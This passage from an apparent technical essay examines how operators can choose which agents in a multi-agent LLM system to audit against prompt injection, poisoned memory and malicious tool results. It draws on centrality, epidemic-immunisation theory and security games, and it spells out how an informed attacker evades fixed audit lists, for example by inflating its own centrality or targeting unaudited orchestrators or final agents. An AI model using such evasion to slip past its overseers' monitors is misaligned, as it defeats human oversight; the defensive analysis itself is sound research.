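Yan and colleagues tested this on chains, trees, stars and random layouts, with agents running GPT-4o-mini. They used five attack settings: misleading prompts on three sets of questions, malicious tool results, and poisoned memory. The defence acted after three rounds, so bad content had time to spread first.

In one comparison on the random layout, they changed only how they chose which points to check, keeping the risk estimates, checks and repairs the same. The table shows the share of agents that remained compromised.

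| Selection method | Misleading prompts | Malicious tool results | Poisoned memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 45.3% | 48.3% | 45.7% |
| Random exploration | 38.0% | 32.7% | 34.3% |
| Riskiest points, chosen singly | 31.0% | 24.0% | 27.3% |
| Following paths (PropGuard) | 18.3% | 7.3% | 7.7% |

Choosing the riskiest points one by one beats chance, but following the paths between them is much better. An agent in the middle of a chain of bad messages may look harmless on its own and so be left off a list of the most suspicious agents. The experiment does not include a centrality ranking, so we can't tell how much PropGuard would gain over auditing hubs. The attacks also came from existing test sets, and an attacker who knew about the inspector might leave less evidence.

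### Choosing actions to audit

A trace is a log of an agent's actions, messages and recorded reasoning. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses traces to select individual actions and does not rank the agents. In the first stage, fixed rules that need little computation check each action before the agent carries it out. Some rules respond to a single action, such as a certain kind of command, and others to a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. In the second stage, a language model reads the trace leading up to each selected action and can block it. The same model had earlier improved the rules and its own auditing instructions over five rounds of practice, using examples of missed attacks and false alarms.

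The method was tested on two simulated systems of agents, with ten attacks and ten harmless runs in each. In the first, an outside attacker tried to get a secret key. In the second, a compromised agent tried to have a data store destroyed under the pretext of maintenance. The method flagged all 20 attacks and none of the harmless runs. Compared with auditing every action, it used 82 percent fewer tokens in the first system and 86 percent fewer in the second.

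Results were weaker on OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of workplace tasks, where the test set had 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs. Auditing every action caught 81.5 percent of the unsafe runs, and the two-stage method caught 72.8 percent with 69 percent fewer tokens. The two-stage method also raised false alarms in 5.9 percent of safe runs, compared with 11.8 percent when every action was audited. But 14 of its 59 detections occurred only because the auditing model's provider refused to process the trace, which Zhang and colleagues counted as a detection. Without those refusals, its detection rate could be as low as 55.6 percent.

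The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that were otherwise missed. In five of them, the rules had not flagged the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded by element number, so the rules had no information about what the agent had clicked on. In the other five runs, the auditor saw the relevant actions but judged them too leniently, so better selection would not have helped.

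The rules in this method are based partly on suspicion and partly on authority. Before any tuning, the only rule was to audit every action that could change something or send information out. Such a rule would flag a worker that runs a destructive command, regardless of its centrality, but might miss an orchestrator that quietly slants a summary.

Selecting by behaviour also requires screening all the activity first, but the screen does not have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose each agent has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, and a lightweight screen flags 80 percent of compromised agents and 5 percent of the others. A flagged worker then has about a 14 percent chance of being compromised and an expected harm of 0.28, compared with 0.02 for an orchestrator that was not flagged. This advantage disappears if the attacker can avoid the screen, and Zhang and colleagues leave attackers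 who know about the monitor to future work.

No one yet knows which of these criteria gives the most protection per audit. *AgentSoV* (2026), which chooses the set of steps to measure that best distinguishes between possible sources of a fault, notes that there is no dedicated benchmark for placing a limited number of monitors in a system of agents.

### Can an attacker change its own centrality?

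A centrality score depends on the accuracy of the links used to compute it, and an agent may control some of its own links. In *Strategic Evasion of Centrality Measures*, Waniek, Woźnica and colleagues (2021) studied how a member of a network could lower its ranking by changing only nearby links. Finding the best set of changes is NP-complete for degree, closeness and betweenness, so no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow. But simple changes often work well, so this difficulty gives auditors little protection.

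They also modelled the contest as a game in which the analyst chooses a centrality measure and the evader responds. No measure was the hardest to escape in every type of network. In simulated scale-free networks, the analyst's best choice was degree 94 percent of the time, because a hub has so many links that dropping a few barely affects its rank. In small-world networks, where most links are local and a few are long, the best choice was nearly always eigenvector centrality. Waniek and Rahwan (2023) found in *Network Members Can Hide from Group Centrality Measures* that members of a group can also lower the whole group's score using only what they know about their own surroundings.

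The ten-agent example has no large hubs, and small changes can alter its ranking. If one of lead B's workers moves to lead A, lead B's score falls from 1.53 to 1.20 and the orchestrator's becomes 1.28. With two audits, the operator would now check lead A and the orchestrator, but not lead B.

An agent can also attract an audit by sending extra messages, even harmless ones. Suppose worker B1 starts exchanging messages with all four of lead A's workers. B1's score jumps from 0.46 to 1.66, the highest in the system. Lead B stays at 1.53, and lead A drops to 1.35 because its workers can now also reach one another through B1. An operator with two audits would check B1 and lead B, leaving lead A unchecked.

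Whether this is possible depends on how the operator draws the graph. If the links come from the design and the software enforces them, worker B1 cannot add any, and lead B cannot give a worker away. If the links come from observed traffic, any agent that can choose whom to message can change its score. On an open platform like Moltbook, every agent can do this. Planners that start their own workers are in between.

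*Hiding in Multilayer Networks* (Waniek, Michalak and Rahwan, 2019) studied people who belong to several networks at once, and found that centrality is harder to manipulate when it is calculated over all the networks together than over each one separately. An operator could similarly combine messages, shared files and permissions in one graph. Using only the links the operator designed would stop agents from manipulating their scores with extra messages, but would also miss unplanned links, such as those on the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised.

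## The argument for auditing hubs first

The strongest reason to start with hubs is that auditing them can limit contagion between agents without disrupting communication. Deleting a few hubs breaks a scale-free network into pieces, which hinders both. If an audit instead catches everything bad that a hub would otherwise pass on, the hub no longer spreads contagion but still hands out tasks and collects results.

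Something similar happens with language models. *BlindGuard* (2025), a method for detecting and isolating corrupted agents, includes a star-shaped system in which an attacked agent at the centre can broadcast to all the others. Cutting that agent's outgoing links stopped the spread. In a randomly linked layout, a wrong answer could still travel along several other paths if the detector made early mistakes.

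Real audits miss some errors, but even an imperfect audit helps a lot at a hub. In the criterion that Xie and colleagues derived, a small error grows if $\beta/\delta$, the rate at which agents adopt errors divided by the rate at which they drop them, exceeds $1/\rho(A)$. For the six-agent star, this limit is 0.45. Suppose an audit blocks 90 percent of the bad messages that an agent sends. Auditing one outer agent raises the limit to 0.49, while auditing the hub raises it to 1.41. Auditing all five outer agents would also raise it to 1.41, because every route between two of them runs through the hub.

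### The epidemic threshold

Physicists worked out the general version of this for diseases and computer viruses soon after the experiment of 2000. *Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) uses a standard model in which a healthy node catches an infection from infected neighbours at rate $\nu$, recovers at rate $\delta$, and can then catch it again. The outcome depends on the ratio $\lambda = \nu/\delta$, called the spreading rate.

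Let $\Theta$ be the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected node. While the infection is rare, a node with $k$ links is infected with probability of about $\lambda k \Theta$. A random link leads to a node of degree $k$ with probability $kP(k)/\langle k \rangle$, so

$$\Theta = \sum_k \frac{kP(k)}{\langle k \rangle}\,\lambda k \Theta = \lambda\,\frac{\langle k^2 \rangle}{\langle k \rangle}\,\Theta$$

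The infection just sustains itself when the factor multiplying $\Theta$ on the right equals 1. This gives the *epidemic threshold*, the spreading rate below which an infection dies out:

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\langle k \rangle}{\langle k^2 \rangle} = \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

This is the same $\kappa$ that set the percolation threshold. A network with a high $\kappa$ survives random losses, but it also lets weak infections persist. For a random graph with a mean degree of 4, $\lambda_c$ is 0.2. For the growth model with the same mean degree, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximation gives about 0.11 at 10,000 nodes and 0.07 at a million. The threshold keeps falling towards zero as the network grows, so any infection, however weak, can persist in a large enough scale-free network.

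That conclusion, like the percolation results, depends on random wiring. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, studied networks in which a node's neighbours tend to be linked to one another and the degrees of linked nodes are correlated, as on the Internet. Both features seem to protect a scale-free network, and the epidemic threshold no longer vanishes.

### Immunising at random and by degree

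*Immunisation* means protecting chosen nodes so that they neither catch nor pass on what is spreading. If an operator immunises a random fraction $g$ of the nodes, each contact is that much less likely to find a node it can infect, and the effective spreading rate falls to $\lambda(1-g)$. The infection dies out once this drops below $\lambda_c$, so the fraction needed is

$$g_c = 1 - \frac{\lambda_c}{\lambda}$$

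If $\lambda_c$ is close to zero, $g_c$ is close to 1, and the operator has to immunise nearly everyone.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani took their alternative from the work on attacks. They reasoned that if removing the best-connected nodes wrecks a network's ability to carry information, immunising those nodes should wreck its ability to carry an infection. Their algebra matches the 2001 attack calculation except for the threshold that $\kappa$ must reach. An attacker has to bring $\kappa$ down to 2 to break up the network, while an immuniser only has to bring it down to $1/\lambda$, which is 4 for a spreading rate of 0.25.

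They tested both strategies at that spreading rate on simulated networks of 10,000 to a million nodes with a mean degree of 6, starting each run with half the susceptible nodes infected. In a network whose nodes all had similar degrees, the infection died out once they had immunised about 38.5 percent of the nodes, whether they picked them at random or by degree. In the growth model, immunising the best-connected 16 percent was enough. Random immunisation in that model reduced the infection slowly and showed no threshold. Their formula does imply a threshold for any finite network, but a high one of about 71 percent for 10,000 nodes and 81 percent for a million.

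The saving is smaller if effort depends on the number of messages. The top 16 percent of nodes in the growth model hold a little over 40 percent of all link ends, so an auditor who had to read every message on those links would save less than half the effort of random immunisation at 10,000 nodes.

The 16 percent comes from simulation. The approximate formula for targeted immunisation, $g_c \simeq e^{-2/m\lambda}$, where $m$ is the smallest degree, gives only 7 percent for the same settings. It assumes that the unprotected nodes can still have very large degrees, which is no longer true once the hubs are immunised. On a real map of the Internet with 6,313 nodes, immunising a random quarter of the nodes cut the infection by less than half, while immunising a very small fraction, chosen from the best-connected nodes, eliminated it.

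The result for networks whose agents have similar degrees matters as much for auditing as the result for hubs, because some systems of agents, such as Vaid's networks, have no hubs. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related pattern for capability. Placing the stronger language models at the hubs worked better than placing them at the edge, and the advantage grew about sevenfold between 8 agents and 50. In networks with weak hubs, the advantage was small at 16 agents and turned negative at 32, though the reversal could be noise.

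Even a real hub matters less if it cannot use all its links at once. *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* compares the usual model, in which hubs are more infectious than other nodes, with one in which all nodes are equally infectious. Immunising the best-connected 0.1 percent of nodes slowed the spread markedly in the usual model but much less in the equal-infectivity model, though hubs there still caught the infection more often. An orchestrator that broadcasts to all its leads fits the usual model, while one that writes to a single agent per round is closer to the equal-infectivity model.

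### Curing hubs without finding all of them

Auditing an agent rarely makes it immune. An operator can delete bad content from an agent's memory, but the agent may read something similar an hour later. Dezső and Barabási (2002) studied this kind of temporary cure in *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*. They allowed for mistakes in identifying hubs by making the rate at which an infected node is cured proportional to $k^{a}$, where $k$ is the node's degree. If $a = 0$, the cure rate does not depend on degree. A very large $a$ corresponds to treating all the hubs without fail, and values in between represent a policy that treats hubs more often but misses some of them.

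In the growth model, the epidemic threshold becomes

$$\lambda_c = a\,m^{a-1}$$

where $m$ is again the smallest degree. The threshold is zero at $a = 0$ and positive for any larger value, so an imperfect list of hubs is still worth using. With $m = 2$, the threshold is 0.15 at $a = 0.25$, 0.35 at $a = 0.5$ and 1 at $a = 1$.

These figures somewhat overstate the policy's benefit. Raising $a$ speeds up cures for hubs without slowing them for other nodes, so part of the improvement comes from a greater capacity to respond. We can correct for this at $a = 1$ by dividing the infection rate by the average cure rate over all nodes. The threshold then falls from 1 to $1/\langle k \rangle$, or 0.25 at a mean degree of 4. That is still far from zero and equals the threshold for a network of identical nodes, so curing in proportion to degree exactly cancels the disadvantage of having hubs.

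Dezső and Barabási also found that policies favouring hubs needed fewer cures, because they left fewer nodes infected at any time. An auditor who favoured hubs could likewise need fewer repairs. The saving doesn't carry over to inspections, because the model assumes that the infected nodes are already known, and finding them is most of the work in an audit.

### Finding hubs without a map

Ranking agents by degree requires a list of the links between them. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, notes that targeted immunisation is so effective because it uses detailed information about the network, but that this also makes it hard to carry out, since people seldom have a full map of a real network. The operator of a designed system has such a map, but nobody had one for the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised.

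*Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposed *acquaintance immunisation*, a way to find hubs without counting links. The method picks a node at random, then immunises a random neighbour of that node. A node with twenty links can be reached through any of its twenty neighbours, so hubs are more likely to be chosen.

In scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, immunising about a quarter of the nodes in this way stops an epidemic, whereas random immunisation has to reach nearly all of them. At an exponent of 2.5, the immuniser has to ask about 81 questions for every 100 nodes, but questions cost less than vaccines. Immunising only nodes that at least two others have named reduces the required share further. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) puts the usual requirement at 20 to 25 percent of nodes,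 which is less than random immunisation needs but more than immunising from a full ranking needs.

A similar method would have worked on the message board. One coordinator's assignments had reached so many agents that an investigator who picked a few agents at random and traced their work back would soon have found the coordinator.

In the ten-agent example, the procedure picks lead A 45 percent of the time and lead B 35 percent. It picks the orchestrator 4.5 percent of the time, less than half as often as a blind draw would, because only the two leads can name it and each has several other neighbours. The method finds agents with many links, so it has the same weakness as degree as a measure of importance.

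Cohen and colleagues also considered that people might try to manipulate the process. They expected less manipulation than in schemes that ask people to report their own number of contacts. They suggested randomly skipping an occasional node that a neighbour has named, and randomly immunising an occasional node that nobody has named. This would make manipulation harder with little loss of efficiency.

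### How MAS-Shield chooses agents

MAS-Shield, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, applies the idea by auditing the 30 percent of agents with the highest summed centrality. It cites the 2000 experiment in support. Small models check the output first, and a panel of larger models decides the doubtful cases.

Two further rules determine whether the system also checks the agents upstream of a selected agent. If the selected agent passes, the system treats the chain of messages leading to it as reliable, skips the agents upstream and moves to the next selected agent. If it fails, the system checks the agents upstream, back to the previous selected agent or the original task, to find where the fault began. After a failure, the algorithm in the appendix instead marks the agents downstream for another audit. An operator would want both checks, to find the source of the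 fault and to catch any errors it caused downstream.

In the main tests, one of six workers was malicious. Attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 21.4 points, and the defence restored 19.8 of those points, or 92.5 percent. When there was no attack, the defence added 13.9 percent to running time, while majority voting added 48 percent.

Auditing a fixed percentage of agents works well in the ten-agent example, where it covers the orchestrator and both leads, but less well in larger hierarchies. In the system with a root planner, ten subplanners and 200 workers, it means auditing 63 agents. Eleven of these are the planners and the other 52 are workers with identical scores, even though auditing the planners alone would already put a check between any two workers.

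An appendix to the paper explains why checking so few agents should be enough. The reasoning has three premises:

- The importance of nodes follows a power law, so a small share of the agents holds most of it.
- Most of the paths along which errors travel therefore pass through an agent in the top 25 to 30 percent.
- When one of those agents passes its audit, the agents upstream of it are sound as well.

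The power law is the least supported part of the argument. The experiment of 2000 measured how many links each node had rather than its importance in general, and one of its two main networks had no power law at all. Agent systems built for a task, including the ones that Wang and colleagues tested, are mostly small trees, stars and chains. But the argument hardly needs a power law. A star is more concentrated than any scale-free network because every path between two outer agents goes through one hub, and an operator who has the list of links can count the paths that pass through audited agents.

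### How often a path avoids every audit

Suppose the operator audits 30 percent of agents without regard to position. About a third of paths through three agents then include no audited agent, since $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$.

Choosing agents by degree does much better, because paths run through hubs more often than through other agents. A message that moves from neighbour to neighbour at random visits each agent in proportion to its number of links. Its chance of meeting an audited agent at each step is therefore the audited agents' share of all link ends. The table gives the results for large networks with a mean degree of 4.

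| Which 30 percent the operator audits | Share of link ends they hold | Chance that three agents in a row are all unaudited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice, any network | 30% | 34% |
| Highest degree, random graph | 48% | 14% |
| Highest degree, growth model | 60% | 6% |

The premise about paths holds for paths picked at random, and it holds more strongly when the hubs are bigger. But if 6 percent of three-agent paths include no audited agent, an attacker who can see the graph will look for one of those.

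There is a better argument for hub-first auditing than the one in the appendix, and it applies even when an attacker chooses the starting point. It treats each audited agent as removed from the network. In the growth model, removing the best-connected 17 percent destroys the giant component, so auditing the best-connected 30 percent leaves the other agents in small, separate pockets. Each unaudited agent has two or three links, most of them to audited agents. If an attacker corrupts an unaudited agent with three links, the bad content reaches, on average, fewer than three other unaudited agents before audited agents block every route. The attacker could search for a larger pocket, but none would contain a sizeable share of the network. If the operator audited a random 30 percent instead, almost all the remaining agents would still form one connected group.

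In the random graph, this protection is not quite complete at 30 percent, because breaking it up takes about 36 percent.

The percolation threshold is the right target if agents never drop an error once they have adopted it, as seemed to happen in the star tests by Xie and colleagues. The error then reaches every unaudited agent connected to the source, however slowly it spreads. If agents correct themselves, an operator can often stop an outbreak with fewer audits.

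But an attack can do harm without spreading. A worker with permission to delete files can delete them without persuading any other agent. In the ten-agent example, auditing only the two leads cuts the orchestrator off from every other unaudited agent, but the orchestrator still writes the final output.

### What a passed audit implies about earlier agents

Skipping the agents upstream of one that passes an audit is safest when any harm must appear in the text the auditor reads. This was the case in the tests of MAS-Shield, where auditors received the original question and judged whether an agent's response was harmless, relevant and correct. If an agent near the end of a discussion gives the right answer for good reasons, it usually doesn't matter that an agent near the beginning lied.

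In other kinds of work, a good output doesn't show that the upstream agents were honest. Suppose worker B2 deletes a backup but sends lead B a correct answer. Lead B's report to the orchestrator is then accurate, so it passes and the rule skips B2. A summary can also hide a corrupted worker. If a lead forwards only the majority view of its workers, its report is the same whether they all agreed or one was corrupted and outvoted. The outvoted worker does no harm in that round but stays in the system.

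Lead A sends results up to the orchestrator, but it also sends instructions down to four workers. If lead A is corrupted, it can send an honest report up and altered instructions down. An auditor who reads only the report would pass lead A, and the workers would act on the altered instructions.

Skipping upstream checks also makes each miss more harmful. If an auditor wrongly passes a selected agent, the system cancels the checks that could have revealed the mistake, whereas after a wrong fail it runs extra checks upstream and may discover the error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their small models could all miss a sophisticated attack, such as a trap spread over several steps of reasoning.

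### A chain of six agents

A simple chain shows a more basic problem. Suppose six agents work in sequence, each passing its result to the next, and agent 6 answers the user. The table shows the sum of the three centralities for each agent. Betweenness follows the direction of the links, while closeness treats them as two-way because later agents cannot reach earlier ones.

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
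| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.53 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.05 | 0.53 |

Thirty percent of six is 1.8, so if the rule rounds up, it audits two agents, 3 and 4. The agent that gives the answer ties for the lowest score. Other ways of handling direction, such as counting only the agents that can reach a given agent and scaling by how many there are, select the same two.

Agents 1 to 4 are well covered, because anything they get wrong has to pass agent 4, but nothing covers agents 5 and 6. If an attacker controls agent 6, the user gets whatever the attacker wants, even if the other five agents work perfectly and both audits pass.

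The appendix would nevertheless count this chain as covered. It defines a path as "effectively audited" if it contains at least one selected agent whose audit covers everything before it. Agent 4 meets that condition, and the definition places no condition on the agents after it. A single audit of agent 6, with a trace back after a failure, would cover all six agents for half the price.

The centralities fail here because an agent scores high mostly by standing between other agents. The last agent, agent 6, stands between the system and the user, who isn't in the graph. Adding the user as a seventh point doesn't fix the score, because agent 4 then ranks first, agents 3 and 5 tie for second, and agent 6 is still outside the top 30 percent.

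This objection is weaker against MAS-Shield's own results than it may seem. Its workers answered the same question, read one another's answers and could revise their own, so the outcome may not have depended on one final agent. In many real chains, though, it does, because one agent researches, another drafts, another edits and the last one publishes.

### Selected, random and full auditing

Wang and colleagues also compared auditing the selected agents with auditing randomly chosen agents and auditing all agents, again with one malicious worker out of six. In the star, accuracy was 90.78 percent with selected agents, 85.67 percent with random agents and 91.12 percent with full auditing. The 90.78 percent figure is also the star's result in the main test on commonsense questions, where accuracy was 91.75 percent without an attack and 68.73 percent under attack without a defence.

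Selecting agents by centrality therefore scored about five points higher than selecting them at random, and auditing the remaining agents added only a third of a point. That further gain is too small to mean anything, because in several other tests a defended team under attack scored higher than the same team with no attack, in one case by 1.7 points. The five-point difference is larger, and is good evidence that auditing the hub of a star helps.

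Random auditing also did surprisingly well, recovering about 74 percent of the accuracy lost to the attack, even though a random draw of one or two of the six agents includes the hub at most a third of the time. Tracing failures back probably explains much of this, because auditing an honest agent that has adopted a wrong answer reveals the fault, and the trace can then lead to its source. An operator might therefore get most of the benefit from following up failures and less from choosing the right agents to audit, but the comparison does not separate the two effects.

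The other layouts give a further reason to doubt that the ranking accounts for most of the protection. The table shows MAS-Shield's results on commonsense questions under mixed attacks.

| Layout | Do the scores differ between agents? | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, MAS-Shield | Share of loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | Yes | 91.46% | 67.86% | 90.64% | 97% |
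| Star | Yes | 91.75% | 68.73% | 90.78% | 96% |
| Tree | Yes | 90.68% | 65.27% | 89.31% | 95% |
| Complete graph | No | 90.93% | 68.79% | 90.13% | 96% |
| Cycle | No | 88.91% | 65.44% | 87.55% | 94% |

In a cycle or a complete graph, every agent has the same position and so the same centrality score. The ranking therefore cannot explain why the defence recovered about as much accuracy there as in the star. One possible reason is that the system audited more than 30 percent of the agents in these layouts. The printed algorithm selects every agent whose score reaches a cut-off, and when all the scores are equal, all six agents reach it. The other possibility is that the system broke the ties arbitrarily and the trace back accounted for the rest of the recovery.

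### Where the malicious agent sat

In these tests, the value of selecting hubs depends heavily on which agent was malicious. If it was the hub of the star, selecting hubs meant checking it directly in every run, compared with a sixth or a third of runs under random selection. If it was an outer agent, auditing the hub could catch only what the hub had adopted.

Wang and colleagues show the attacker's position in a diagram of the five layouts. They give no reason for the choice and report no results for the same layout with the attacker elsewhere. Their results therefore do not show how the defence performs in a chain whose last agent is corrupted, where the score should do worst. This comparison is not hard to run. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), a study of how groups of language-model agents cope with faulty members, placed its malicious agents at random, at the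 most central positions and at the least central ones.

The malicious agent in MAS-Shield's tests also did not adapt to the audits. It followed one of four fixed sets of instructions: to distract the other agents from their roles, argue for a false answer, push a prejudiced view, or make harmful content sound appealing. The instructions for false answers included mixing in true statements to make errors hard to notice, but none of the four sets mentioned audits, identified which positions the system checks, or suggested behaving well under scrutiny. Wang and colleagues also tested malicious workers that colluded with malicious auditors. This is a stronger attack on how outputs are judged, but not on how the system chooses which agents to judge.

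Hub-first auditing has good support against accidental faults and content that spreads without anyone steering it. Immunisation theory predicts large savings wherever some agents have many more links than others, and the star comparison agrees. Neither the theory nor the tests include an opponent who sees the list of audited agents and picks a target not on it. MAS-Shield draws its small auditing models at random so that an attacker cannot predict which ones will judge an output. But it chooses the agents to audit by a fixed calculation, and anyone who can see the work graph can repeat it and find the 70 percent of agents it leaves out.

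## An attacker who knows which agents are audited

An attacker can evade a fixed list of audits by taking over an agent that isn't on it, without having to fool any auditor. Suppose the operator of the ten-agent example can run two audits per round and always audits the two agents with the highest summed centrality, leads A and B. The attacker does the same calculation, sees that nobody audits the orchestrator, and takes it over, causing a harm of 10. If the operator switches to another fixed list, the attacker switches to an agent that isn't on the new one.

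Game theorists have studied this problem for decades, mostly for airports, arms control and tax offices. They usually recommend choosing audits partly at random, with odds that depend on how much harm each target could do.

### Committing to probabilities

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing a response. A *security game* applies this to guards and attackers. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) defines a version in which a defender has fewer guards than targets and commits to a probability of covering each target. The attacker learns these probabilities by surveillance and then attacks one target, without knowing where the guards will be that day.

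For auditing, the targets are agents. The operator audits agent $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the probabilities add up to the audit budget. Assume that an audit never misses, that a detected attacker does no harm, and that all agents are equally costly to compromise. An attacker who chooses agent $i$ then expects to do harm of

$$h_i(1-p_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the harm from an undetected compromise. The attacker picks the agent with the highest value, and the operator tries to make that highest value as low as possible.

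A fixed list is the special case in which every audit probability is 0 or 1. It fails because the attacker can target the most harmful agent whose audit probability is 0 and run no risk. Kiekintveld and colleagues compare this to rock, paper, scissors, where a player who commits to one move is certain to lose.

The operator's best plan makes the top targets equally attractive to the attacker. If one agent offered the attacker more than any other, the operator could make the attacker's best option worse by moving some audit probability to that agent from one the attacker would not have chosen. Such moves stop helping only when the top targets are equally attractive and the operator never audits the rest.

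Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this method to place checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and to schedule patrols by bomb-sniffing dogs. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes that system, ARMOR, and a similar one that assigns air marshals to flights. The use of these systems shows that security staff can work with randomised schedules, but it is weak evidence that the schedules stop attacks, because attacks on airports are rare.

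### Two audits among ten agents

In the ten-agent example, the orchestrator's harm is 10, each lead's is 6 and each worker's is 2. Let $v$ be the expected harm that the best plan leaves to the attacker. Levelling the orchestrator and the leads at $v$ requires

$$10(1-p_O) = 6(1-p_L) = v$$

so $p_O = 1 - v/10$ and $p_L = 1 - v/6$. If the operator spends both audits on these three agents, the probabilities add up to 2:

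$$\left(1-\frac{v}{10}\right) + 2\left(1-\frac{v}{6}\right) = 2$$

This gives $v = 30/13$, or 2.31. The operator audits the orchestrator with probability 10/13, or 0.77, and each lead with probability 8/13, or 0.62. The attacker would gain only 2 from a worker, which is less than $v$, so the operator leaves all seven workers unaudited.

The operator still has to turn these probabilities into two audits per round. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that this is always possible when any guard can cover any target. Here, out of every 13 rounds, the operator audits the orchestrator and lead A in 5, the orchestrator and lead B in 5, and both leads in 3, in a random order.

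With three audits, the same plan would push the orchestrator and leads below 2, and the attacker would turn to the workers. All ten agents then have to be level:

$$\left(1-\frac{v}{10}\right) + 2\left(1-\frac{v}{6}\right) + 7\left(1-\frac{v}{2}\right) = 3$$

The solution is $v = 1.78$, with audit probabilities of 0.82 for the orchestrator, 0.70 for each lead and 0.11 for each worker. The plan includes audits of workers only when the budget exceeds about 2.13 audits per round, the amount needed to reduce $v$ to 2 by auditing the three central agents alone.

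The table compares these plans with simpler ones. The third column gives the expected harm if one agent fails at random, and the last column gives the harm from an informed attacker.

| Audits | Plan | Random error | Informed attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Highest centrality: both leads | 2.40 | 10 |
| 2 | Uniformly random | 2.88 | 8 |
| 2 | Highest harm: orchestrator and one lead | 2.00 | 6 |
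| 2 | Best random plan | 2.09 | 2.31 |
| 3 | Orchestrator and both leads | 1.40 | 2 |
| 3 | Best random plan | 1.78 | 1.78 |

As with networks, the best way to audit depends on whether the threat is random errors or an informed attacker. Fixed lists ranked by harm do best against random errors, while random plans do best against an informed attacker.

Whether the operator should randomise audits or use a fixed list depends on the audit budget. With two audits, randomising adds 0.09 to the error column and takes 3.69 off the attack column, so it is the better choice if even 3 percent of failures are informed attacks. With three audits, it adds 0.38 and takes off 0.22, so the fixed list is better unless attackers cause more than about 63 percent of failures. Hub-first auditing is therefore reasonable when the budget covers every agent that could do serious harm, but it is dangerous when the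 budget is even one audit short of that.

Uniform random auditing does badly in both columns. An attacker can't predict which agents will be audited, but most audits go to workers, and the orchestrator is not audited four times out of five. Randomizing helps only if agents that could do more harm are more likely to be audited.

A real operator would have to guess the harm values. If the orchestrator's harm value were actually 20 instead of 10, the attacker would get 4.6 instead of 2.31 under the best two-audit plan. That is much more, but still less than the 6 the attacker gets under the fixed list based on harm.

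### Attackers who can't watch, and attackers who strike several agents

These calculations assume that the attacker knows the audit probabilities. Someone attacking a company's internal system may not, so the operator could worry that a plan designed for an attacker who knows them performs badly against one who doesn't.

Korzhyk and colleagues show that this worry is mostly unnecessary. In security games where a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the defender's best plan against an attacker who observes it is also an equilibrium plan when the attacker can't observe it and both sides choose at once. The operator can therefore use the same plan in both cases. The ten-agent example is simpler because the attacker's gain exactly equals the operator's loss, and in such games the two solutions are the same.

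Much of this no longer holds when an attacker can hit several targets at once. In Korzhyk and colleagues' experiments with such attackers, the plan designed for an attacker who observes it was often not an equilibrium plan for one who can't.

In the example, suppose the operator has three audits and the harms from different agents add up. Under the fixed list, an attacker who corrupts several workers does a harm of 2 with each, up to 14 for all seven. Under the random plan, each corrupted agent does an average harm of 1.78. The random plan leaves less harm until the attacker corrupts eight agents, when it leaves 14.2 and the fixed list still leaves 14. An attacker who corrupts nearly every agent gains little from knowing which ones are audited, so the operator does best by auditing the most harmful agents every time.

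### Penalties and specialised auditors

So far, a detected attacker gains nothing and loses nothing. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds a penalty. Its main example is a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The hospital chooses the audit probabilities and a punishment $x$ for anyone it catches. Punishment also hurts the hospital, because a fearful workplace is less productive.

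In the notation used here, the attacker expects $h_i(1-p_i) - x\,p_i$ from agent $i$. The operator deters the attack altogether if this is zero or less for every agent, which requires

$$p_i \ge \frac{h_i}{h_i + x}$$

With two audits per round, the ten-agent system can meet this condition for all ten agents if $x$ is about 13. The attacker would have to lose more from one detection than it would gain from the best possible attack.

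Penalties are a doubtful substitute for audits against outside attackers. An employee who tampers with an agent can lose their job, but someone who plants instructions on a web page and waits for an agent to read them risks almost nothing. Isolating the agent then penalizes its operator instead of the attacker.

A sequel, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014), handles auditors who can each check only some of the targets, such as managers who audit only their direct reports, or separate teams for financial and privacy violations. If only certain auditors can check a group of targets, the audit probabilities in that group can't add up to more than the number of those auditors.

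This can matter a lot in a small system. Suppose one of our two auditors can check only lead A and its workers, and the other only the orchestrator, lead B and lead B's workers. The second auditor now has to cover the orchestrator and lead B alone:

$$\left(1-\frac{v}{10}\right) + \left(1-\frac{v}{6}\right) = 1$$

The attacker's best expected harm rises from 2.31 to 3.75. The first auditor has spare time but can't use it where the danger is. Assigning one auditor to each branch is tidier, but it weakens coverage at the top.

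*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies for such games, but lists finite numbers of agents and noisy or partial verification among its open problems. Both apply to an operator with ten agents and an auditing model that sometimes makes mistakes.

### Attackers who stay in place

Repeated rounds favour the random plan when a compromise lasts, for example because bad content sits in an agent's memory. With three audits, each worker is audited with probability 0.11 in each round. The draws are independent, so the operator catches a corrupted worker within 20 rounds with probability $1 - 0.89^{20}$, or about 90 percent. Under the fixed list, a corrupted worker that is left out can stay indefinitely.

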